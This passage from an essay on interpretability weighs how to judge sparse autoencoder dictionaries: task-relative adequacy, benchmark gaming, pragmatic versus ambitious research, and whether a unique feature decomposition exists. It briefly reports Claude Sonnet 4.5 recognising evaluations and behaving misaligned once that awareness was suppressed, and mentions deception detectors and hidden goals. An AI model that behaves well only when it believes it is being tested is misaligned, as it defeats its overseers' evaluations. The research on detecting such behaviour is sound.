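The purpose of a dictionary often determines how to weight the tasks, so its quality need not be arbitrary, even though anyone can put their favourite first by choosing suitable weights. Suppose a company uses a dictionary to flag documents and to remove an unwanted signal from a classifier. Each extra 0.01 on probing saves its staff 15 hours a year, and each extra 0.01 on removal saves 5 hours. Choosing A over B gains 150 hours on probing and loses 100 on removal, so the company should choose A. Another company, for which these improvements save different amounts of time, might correctly choose B.

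The philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) makes a similar case about scientific models in *Model Evaluation*, arguing that scientists should assess them by their adequacy for particular purposes. She says a model's adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on its fit with the system it represents. For example, a highly accurate weather model would be useless for tomorrow's forecast if it took two days to run. This judgement is relative to a purpose, but it isn't a matter of taste, because whether the forecast will arrive in time is a fact.

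Dictionaries fit this account well. An SAE with an L0 of 500 may be adequate for an automated editing tool but inadequate for a person who has to read the active latents. Task-relative adequacy is stricter than Parker's standard in one respect, because it depends on how a dictionary compares with the available alternatives. Under Parker's standard, a model can be adequate for a purpose even if a better one exists.

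Stating the purpose doesn't help when it is as broad as "understanding language models", which doesn't determine how to weigh probing against removal. Somebody who publishes a dictionary for general use also can't know what its users will want, so the honest course is to report the score for each task separately, as SAEBench does.

### Directions trained for the task

A more serious objection is that a dictionary may have no role once the purpose is precise. Someone who has specified the task and collected examples can train a direction for it, and earlier comparisons suggest that this direction will usually do better than a dictionary. People applying the standard would then keep choosing something other than a dictionary.

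Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better.

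One reply is to fix the dictionary before anyone reveals the tasks. Let $T$ be a specified population of tasks and $s_t(D)$ the score of dictionary $D$ on task $t$. The dictionary's quality is then its average score on tasks drawn from this population:

$$Q(D) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,[\,s_t(D)\,]$$

A designer who doesn't know that harmful intent will be tested can't add a special direction for it to the dictionary. This makes the comparison between dictionaries fair, and it matches how people use public SAEs, which someone else trained before the users had their question.

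But it only partly answers the objection. Someone with labelled examples can still train a probe after learning the task, and by the standard of task-relative adequacy that probe is one of the alternatives. The dictionary has an advantage only if people are limited in what they can do at that stage, for example because they have no labels, not yet knowing which concept to look for, or because they have too many tasks to handle separately.

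The second case depends on cost. If a dictionary costs $F$ to train and $c$ to use on each task, and a separate probe costs $p$ per task, the dictionary becomes cheaper after

$$n > \frac{F}{p - c}$$

tasks. With a training cost of 1,000 hours of work, one hour per task with the dictionary and five hours per task without it, the threshold is 250 tasks. Someone who downloads a public SAE has no training cost, so the dictionary saves time from the first task. The saving is worthwhile only if the results are good enough, and the probing results with very few labels show that a shortage of labels doesn't guarantee it.

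The reply therefore keeps the standard coherent, but dictionaries may still fail to meet it. That seems right, because a test that dictionaries were certain to pass would not help anyone decide whether to train them. Smith and colleagues accepted the risk of failure when they chose harmful intent as a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability.

### Scores as targets

Once researchers design dictionaries to score well, the scores may stop measuring what they were meant to measure, an instance of Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such statements and still miss strategic deception.

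Researchers have already made reconstruction at a given L0 a target. Google DeepMind says its interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and would have progressed faster by measuring performance on tasks. The team could not tell from a smaller but still nonzero error what SAEs could do. SAEBench's eight metrics are harder to game together than a single one, but its datasets are public, so designers can tune new SAEs on them.

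One remedy is to keep some tasks secret until the designs are final, but changing only the datasets may not be enough. If SCR gives higher scores to dictionaries that spread a concept over many latents, a secret SCR task with two new professions will probably do the same. The organisers would have to keep whole kinds of test secret, such as an editing task for designers who have seen only probing and ablation.

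Secret tasks also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose 20 equally good dictionaries are scored on the same secret tasks, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will be about 0.019 above their shared true value on average. If the winning dictionary's designer publishes that result and others copy the design, the field has started to select designs based on noise. Testing the winner on new tasks would reveal the mistake.

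### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Late in 2025, the choice between these standards became part of a wider dispute about the aims of the field. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his Google DeepMind team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses a goal that would help make the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, then a "proxy task" on current models that tracks progress towards it. These are real tasks, unlike the proxy measures used to compare SAEs. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting and probing, and developing more complicated ones only when those fail.

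Google DeepMind proposes a useful check on any such task, which is to ask whether success would make you believe you had made progress towards the real goal. The task can itself test understanding, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model acting deceptively. The team thinks people should judge ambitious work by its results on tasks too, not by approximation error, but doesn't say that such work should stop.

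*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares pursuing this aim to using a debugger, which can expose many mistaken assumptions at once, whereas adding print statements gives only a little information each time. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future systems, which may be very different from current ones.

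Gao agrees that the field needs measurable progress and thinks ambitious work is already making it. One of his proposed measures is whether people can explain when each feature activates. To test this, a researcher predicts the activations from the explanations, substitutes the predictions into the model, and checks whether the model still performs well. Another measure is whether a proposed circuit, meaning the set of components responsible for a behaviour, is necessary and sufficient for that behaviour.

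As evidence of progress, he compares the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found for the indirect object task in 2022 with circuits from his team's recent work. The earlier circuit had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the newer ones explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team trained new models specifically to have simple circuits, which he acknowledges makes the comparison less direct.

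These measures fit the standard of adequacy for a purpose. Gao's purpose is complete explanation, and his substitution test defines what would count as success. By his own account, though, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures, so they can't help anyone choose between today's dictionaries. Gao therefore uses weaker measures for now. As with DeepMind's tasks, the question is whether doing well on these measures leads towards the real goal.

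A reader's comment under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questions whether the goal is attainable. The reader argues that answering any question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model that might invalidate the answer, which is more detail than anyone could track. If Gao would accept explanations that are only more robust than those from other methods, the reader sees little difference between his aim and the pragmatic one.

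One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that looking for impact within about ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had them. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. DeepMind allows curiosity-driven work, but recommends a fixed period of exploration, ideally about two weeks, followed by a search for a task to validate the results. Under this rule, a dictionary whose main use nobody has thought of would get no credit. That reflects the limited evidence available at the time and shouldn't count as a finding that the dictionary is useless.

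*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to comparing interpretability methods with methods that don't use a model's internals. Using the internals takes extra work, and the interpretability methods that survive the comparison may not be the ones that produce understanding. The objection is justified if the purpose is understanding and the score doesn't measure it. A company that only wants to catch harmful requests has no reason to give a method credit for the extra work.

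DeepMind has the stronger argument on how to choose a dictionary now, because its tasks can distinguish between the candidate dictionaries and Gao's strongest measures can't. Its argument is weaker as a prediction of what ambitious research could achieve with another decade of work, and the team says it can't rule out success.

### Which versions of the standard are well defined

"Good for a purpose" can mean several things, and they don't all give an answer:

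| Version of the standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score on one task | A ranking, possibly with ties |
| At least as good on every task in a list, and better on one | A partial order |
| Above a stated minimum on every task in a list | A yes or no for each dictionary |
| Highest weighted total, with the weights and scales fixed by a purpose | A ranking for that purpose |
| Highest average over a specified population of tasks | A ranking for that population |
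| Better on most tasks | Sometimes no ranking |
| Good for downstream tasks in general | No definite result |

The population average is closest to what people seem to mean by a good general-purpose dictionary, but it is hard to estimate. SAEBench's 35 probing tasks come from only five datasets, so we learn less from them about new concepts than we would from 35 unrelated tasks. Someone also has to decide which tasks belong in the population. In the example above, A may come first if most of them are probing tasks, but B will if most are removal tasks.

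Claims of the kind in the table's last row, such as "Matryoshka SAEs are the best design", fail because nothing settles that choice. A narrower claim, such as "Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of SAEBench's eight measures, on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 between 40 and 200", is well defined, and users can check whether those measures are relevant to their purpose.

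## Whether judging by purpose gives up the one correct decomposition

Someone can pick a dictionary by its results on a stated task without asking whether it is the correct one. Many early SAE researchers hoped to answer that question, but the instability of trained SAEs has led some researchers to doubt that it has an answer. A network could still have a correct decomposition that SAEs fail to find, so evidence against SAEs is not necessarily evidence that no correct decomposition exists.

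### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues define canonical units as complete, atomic (indivisible) and unique. Uniqueness means that every sound method of finding the units in a given network produces the same list, apart from order and scale.

A dictionary can have some of these properties without the others. In the example of objects with three colours and three shapes, the dictionary of nine combinations such as "blue square" is complete but not atomic, while one with only the three colours is atomic but incomplete. A dictionary of all three colours and all three shapes is both complete and atomic, but it would not be unique if six other directions rebuilt the same activations equally well and just as sparsely.

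### Stitching latents into a smaller SAE

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they could add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and see whether the reconstruction improved.

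Suppose the activation is $(3, 1)$ and the small dictionary reconstructs it as $(3, 0)$, with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent that contributes $(0, 1)$ reduces the error to 0, so this latent carries information that the small dictionary lacked. Adding one that contributes $(3, 0)$ instead gives $(6, 0)$ and raises the error to 10. The dictionary now counts the same information twice, so this latent can only replace an old one.

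Larger SAEs had latents of both kinds. For example, the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest directions in the SAE with 768 latents had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the phrase appeared, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. The smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete. The method can't show that the largest SAE is incomplete too, since there is no larger SAE to take latents from.

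### SAEs trained on another SAE's directions

To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Large SAEs seem to have many latents that combine things small SAEs represent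 separately, as one would expect from the coloured shapes.

This result is evidence that the large SAE's latents are not atomic, but it is weaker evidence than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, so whatever is specific to Einstein may lie in the other 45%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights and involves no test on activations or interventions. The network might still use a direction as a whole even if an experimenter can write it as a sum of others.

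### How many latents two training runs share

The easiest way to test uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

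Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other SAE was unrelated. So a single run is one of several possible results, and it misses concepts that appear in other runs.

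The amount of overlap depends on the SAE and the measure. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it, while longer training and the ReLU design increased it. In a control experiment by Leask and colleagues, 94% of the latents in one SAE had a close match in another trained from a different seed. But those SAEs had only 3,072 latents, and a latent counted as matched if just one decoder direction in the other SAE was similar.

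Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs, partly because people could then reuse descriptions of latents instead of starting again with each SAE. They use the mean correlation coefficient from the synthetic benchmarks, but compare two trained dictionaries with each other instead of comparing a trained one with the true one. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations scored about 0.80.

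This is compatible with a low share of matched latents. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have a cosine of 0.6, the average is 0.80, but only half pass a threshold of 0.7. The disagreement about designs is harder to explain, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU. In a small synthetic test by Song and colleagues, TopK scored 0.97 at recovering the true directions and a standard SAE scored 0.63. That test gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and gave TopK the correct number of active latents, but nobody knows either number for a language model.

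Song and colleagues also cite a theorem under which two dictionaries must agree, apart from order and scale. It requires that both rebuild the data exactly with at most $k$ active latents, and that no two different sets of values with at most $k$ active produce the same activation. It also requires suitable data. The theorem guarantees agreement for a particular set of

$$n = k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples, where $d$ is the dictionary size. With 16 latents and three active, that is about 940,000. With 16,384 latents and 20 active, it is a number with more than 130 digits. Fewer examples may be enough, as the synthetic test suggests with its 50,000, but the theorem gives no assurance about the SAEs that people actually train.

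Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the latents are correct, either. Two SAEs could agree perfectly even though the "short" latent has absorbed "starts with S" in both. Song and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for canonical units, but not sufficient.

| Experiment | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching | Completeness of the smaller SAEs | A large enough SAE might be complete |
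| Meta-SAEs | Atomicity of a large SAE's latents | Other training might keep the parts separate |
| Repeated training | Uniqueness of what training produces | The network might have one set of features that training finds only in part |

Every entry in the middle column is a property of trained SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training loss, which has many local minima where training can stop. Two runs that stop at different minima can't both have found the one correct decomposition, but it may still exist.

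### The argument for several levels

A philosophical argument goes further and questions whether researchers should expect a single answer at all. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, start from how scientists explain things by mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

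1. Mechanisms have several levels. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it has a mechanism of its own, in which ion channels open and close.
2. No level is the truly mechanistic one, and lower levels are not more real than higher ones.
3. Which level matters most depends largely on what the researcher wants to do, such as control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises, or detect deception.
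4. So people should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and not by how well it mirrors a unique real structure.

The position behind this, explanatory pluralism, holds that understanding a system often takes several models made for different aims. On this view, if feature splitting leaves a small SAE with one latent for base64 and a larger one with three, both SAEs could be right, whereas a researcher who expects a single true list of features has to ask which SAE is wrong.

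### Are dictionary sizes levels?

The claim that mechanisms have levels is hard to dispute for neural networks, which have weights, neurons, attention heads and circuits. Applying it to dictionaries takes an extra step. Ion channels are parts of a neuron, and their joint activity makes it fire. A latent for digits in base64 text represents a narrower category than the base64 latent, as "spaniel" does compared with "dog", but it is not part of that latent in the way that an ion channel is part of a neuron. Both categories can be real, so the pluralist reading of splitting is still tenable, but the analogy with biology supports it less than it appears to.

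The existence of levels also doesn't explain why different training runs produce different latents. Two SAEs of the same size and design, trained on the same layer and data, are presumably at the same level. If most of their latents differ, a pluralist has to say either that two quite different accounts are correct at that level or that at least one is partly wrong.

The runs might still agree on something other than individual directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) on how often a latent reappears in independent runs. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones differed from run to run but lay largely within the same subspaces, much as two people might draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. The subspaces would then be a fact about the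 network, even though the directions found within them depend on the training run.

### Correct descriptions at each level

A realist, who thinks there are facts about which decomposition is correct, can accept that no level of description is privileged. A chemist and a biologist can both describe a cell accurately, and either can make mistakes. Similarly, if a network can be described at several levels, there is no single correct description of the whole network, but each level could still have one correct description.

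The same reply implies that a researcher's aim determines which question to ask about the network and doesn't affect the answer. Somebody who wants to edit facts about cities has a reason to look for a country feature and a language feature, but whether the model keeps the two apart doesn't depend on what that person wants. In the original RAVEL experiments, five supervised methods all failed to separate country from language cleanly in Llama2-7B, although the experimenters wanted to separate them.

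Williams and colleagues could accept much of this. Causal understanding, prediction and intervention are demanding criteria, and a decomposition that misdescribes the network will fail at least one of them in some case. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that one decomposition is correct regardless of explanatory context, but they can still accept that there are many facts about what works in each context.

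### Why a dictionary might succeed on unforeseen tasks

Realists can also reply that if a dictionary trained without labels later does well on tasks its designer never considered, that success needs an explanation. One explanation is that the dictionary captured real structure in the network, which the different tasks all depend on. Judging dictionaries only by their results leaves the success unexplained. People make a similar argument for believing in electrons, since it would be odd if theories about electrons kept making correct predictions and electrons didn't exist.

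The argument depends on how successful the decomposition is, and SAEs have a mixed record. The toxic persona latent is a good example of an unforeseen use, but ordinary probes beat SAE latents on most known concepts, and partly random dictionaries do better than one might expect on some tests. A dictionary with two million latents also gives an investigator two million chances to find something useful, so a few successes are weak evidence about the other latents.

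A dictionary can also succeed when it divides the information differently from the network. Makelov and colleagues suspected that their SAEs contained overlapping name latents, such as one for Mary or Alice, and such latents can work well for editing. Success on new tasks is therefore good evidence that a dictionary has captured some real structure, but weaker evidence that its individual latents match the network's units.

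### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is the most ambitious defence of a single decomposition. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg try to explain away the evidence against such a decomposition. They assume that every activation or embedding is exactly a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary of $M$ features, with at most $K$ active at once. They prove that, if the features occur in varied enough combinations and strengths, no other suitable dictionary can describe the same data with fewer active features per input. A smaller dictionary could describe the data only by using at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

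In their analogy, someone who always sees trees beside sidewalks might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word that subtracts the sidewalk. If what they see varies enough, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more economical.

In the coloured-shapes example, if blue and square always occur at strength 1, every blue square has the activation $(1, 1)$, and one "blue square" latent is enough. If blue can have strength 3 while square has strength 1, the activation can also be $(3, 1)$, which isn't a multiple of $(1, 1)$, so the single latent no longer fits. The theorem requires strengths to vary freely in this way. It also requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, but no object in the example is both red and blue. Many properties in language also exclude each other, so the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold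 exactly.

A second theorem implies that dictionaries that are too small recover the most common features first, and that larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. It requires further assumptions, including a suitable number of active latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested these predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models.

About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents matched a direction in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched. For principal components, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

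The theory also predicts that a general latent that disappears through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. The table shows the share of inputs with each prefix on which the best "starts with a" latent fired:

| SAE size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the largest SAE, the general latent fired on nearly everything it should, and "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as" also had their own latents. The dip at the middle size disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which would make it a fault of the training settings rather than a sign that the network lacks definite features.

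This conflicts with Leask and colleagues' conclusion that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter. For example, one used token activations from GPT-2 and the other used embeddings of whole texts. It would help to repeat the meta-SAE experiment on a large SAE with more active latents. If latents like Einstein's still broke into the same parts, too much sparsity could not be the whole explanation.

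Even under the theory's assumptions, uniqueness weakens for features in a hierarchy. Suppose "animal" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "dog" has $(0, 1)$, and both are active at strength 1. The activation $(1, 1)$ is also

$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(-1, 1)$$

so a dictionary could give "dog" the direction $(-1, 1)$ and raise the value of "animal" whenever there is a dog. The two dictionaries agree on when each feature is active but disagree on the direction for "dog". A detector would work equally well with either. Someone who steers with the second "dog" direction would push the model away from "animal" at the same time.

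The evidence challenges the view that SAE features are arbitrary, although about 30% of the directions in the smaller SAEs did not persist. It doesn't show that the models compute with these features, because the experiments compared dictionaries with one another and with labelled categories but did not intervene on the models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing the predictions on the internal activations of language models next.

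### Looking for parts in the weights

An SAE sees only activations, so many dictionaries can fit the same data. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the network's weights instead. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder, and train these to meet four requirements:

- All the pieces together add up to the original weights.
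- As few as possible are needed on any one input.
- Removing any selection of the unneeded ones leaves the output intact.
- Each piece involves as little computation as possible.

Requiring the output to stay correct when any subset of the unneeded pieces is removed is much stricter than requiring it only when all of them are removed at once, and it works against feature splitting. Suppose a network handles letters and digits with a single weight of 1. A decomposition that splits this into a letter piece of 1 and a digit piece of 1 needs a third piece of −1 so that the pieces sum to 1. On a letter, only the letter piece seems necessary, and removing the other two leaves the correct weight of 1. But removing just the digit piece leaves 1 − 1 = 0, which makes the output wrong. Training searches for the removals that do the most damage, so it would penalize this split.

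Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report less splitting than in the activation-based methods they compared it with. By editing the weights by hand, they also changed part of how the model predicts emotions. The network constrains the choice of parts more here than in an SAE, because the parts have to add up to the network's actual weights. The choice still depends on people's judgement of what makes a good part, such as the preference for simple ones. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parts with all these properties would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

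### Three views of what tasks are for

The disagreement leaves room for three positions on how tasks relate to correctness.

The evidence view treats a task score as evidence about the network's one correct decomposition, so a dictionary can score best on every test and still be wrong. The task-only view treats the score as the standard itself, so a dictionary that scores best on every relevant test has no further fault. On the middle view, the purpose determines the level of description, and the network determines which descriptions at that level are true.

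Suppose two SAEs from different training runs do equally well on every task, although half their latents differ. On the evidence view, at most one of them is correct, and better tests might show which. On the task-only view, either will do, and there is no further question of which is correct. On the middle view, the next step is to find out what the two have in common. If the differing latents span the same subspace, a claim about that subspace may be true of the network even if it is false that one of the subspace's axes is a unit of the network.

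Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for applying the middle view in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They advise researchers to treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. Researchers choose a level based on the phenomenon, and evidence from neighbouring levels can show that the choice was wrong. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode information about an animal's task from a group of neurons after leaving out every neuron that was individually selective for that information. An account based on single selective neurons would have missed how the brain organised it.

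Without such checks, the middle view could become the same as the task-only view. If any dictionary that works counts as having its own level, then no dictionary that works can be false. Requiring a level to be tested against its neighbours prevents this, since a proposed unit can be useful and still fail.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence identifies an equivalence class, meaning all the explanations that can't be told apart using the available observations and interventions. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, two dictionaries that give the same results on every probing task may give different results under intervention, as a trained SAE and a copy with a shuffled decoder do.

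This supports describing results modestly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features. Paulo and Belrose similarly call them a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Both descriptions fit the evidence, and a realist can accept them because they concern what SAEs have found so far.

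Adopting task-relative adequacy therefore doesn't by itself mean giving up the search for a correct decomposition. Only the task-only view gives up that search, and someone can use the standard to choose a tool while holding either of the other views. The middle view fits the present evidence best. It allows both broad and narrow latents to be useful, and it still leaves a reason to investigate disagreement between training runs. The evidence view will become more plausible if the predictions of the atomic theory hold up inside language models and interventions confirm that the models use the recurring features.

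### What a task success supports

The three views call for different kinds of evidence, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* offers a way to sort them. It distinguishes six claims that a researcher might make about a feature:

| Claim | What it says | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations contain some information about the property | A probe that beats guessing |
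| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read the property to a stated accuracy | A linear probe or a one-latent classifier that reaches that accuracy |
| Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction | A match with known directions, as in synthetic data |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place of the activation | A small rise in the model's loss after the replacement |
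| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Ablation, swapping or steering, with a check on the pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | Correct predictions about new interventions |

Establishing one of these claims does not necessarily establish another. For example, an SAE can preserve a model's behaviour without identifying the model's features, and a direction can be correct even if no one knows what the network does with it.

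A latent that detects French with 97% accuracy supports accessibility but not identification, since many directions that overlap with the true one would also separate French from other languages. Accessibility is enough for a company that only needs to sort documents. But someone who holds the evidence view cares about identification, which no task in SAEBench tests directly. Showing that the latents are canonical units would also require showing that the whole dictionary is complete and atomic.

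Interventions support a different claim, which is easy to overstate. If raising a latent makes a model refuse requests, Joshi and colleagues would accept that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the latent is the refusal mechanism or that raising it will work against new jailbreaks.

Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. When researchers temporarily silenced one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had apparently disrupted other circuits that could adjust to the region's loss over time. Similarly, when an experimenter removes attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate within a single run. The size of an ablation's effect therefore depends on both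 the part removed and how the rest of the network responds.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest claim to support. Success on unforeseen tasks matters most for this claim, because an explanation that researchers adjust after each experiment can fit any number of results. To test the toxic persona explanation, researchers could take several new fine-tuning datasets and, before training on any of them, predict which ones would strengthen the latent and make GPT-4o give malicious answers.
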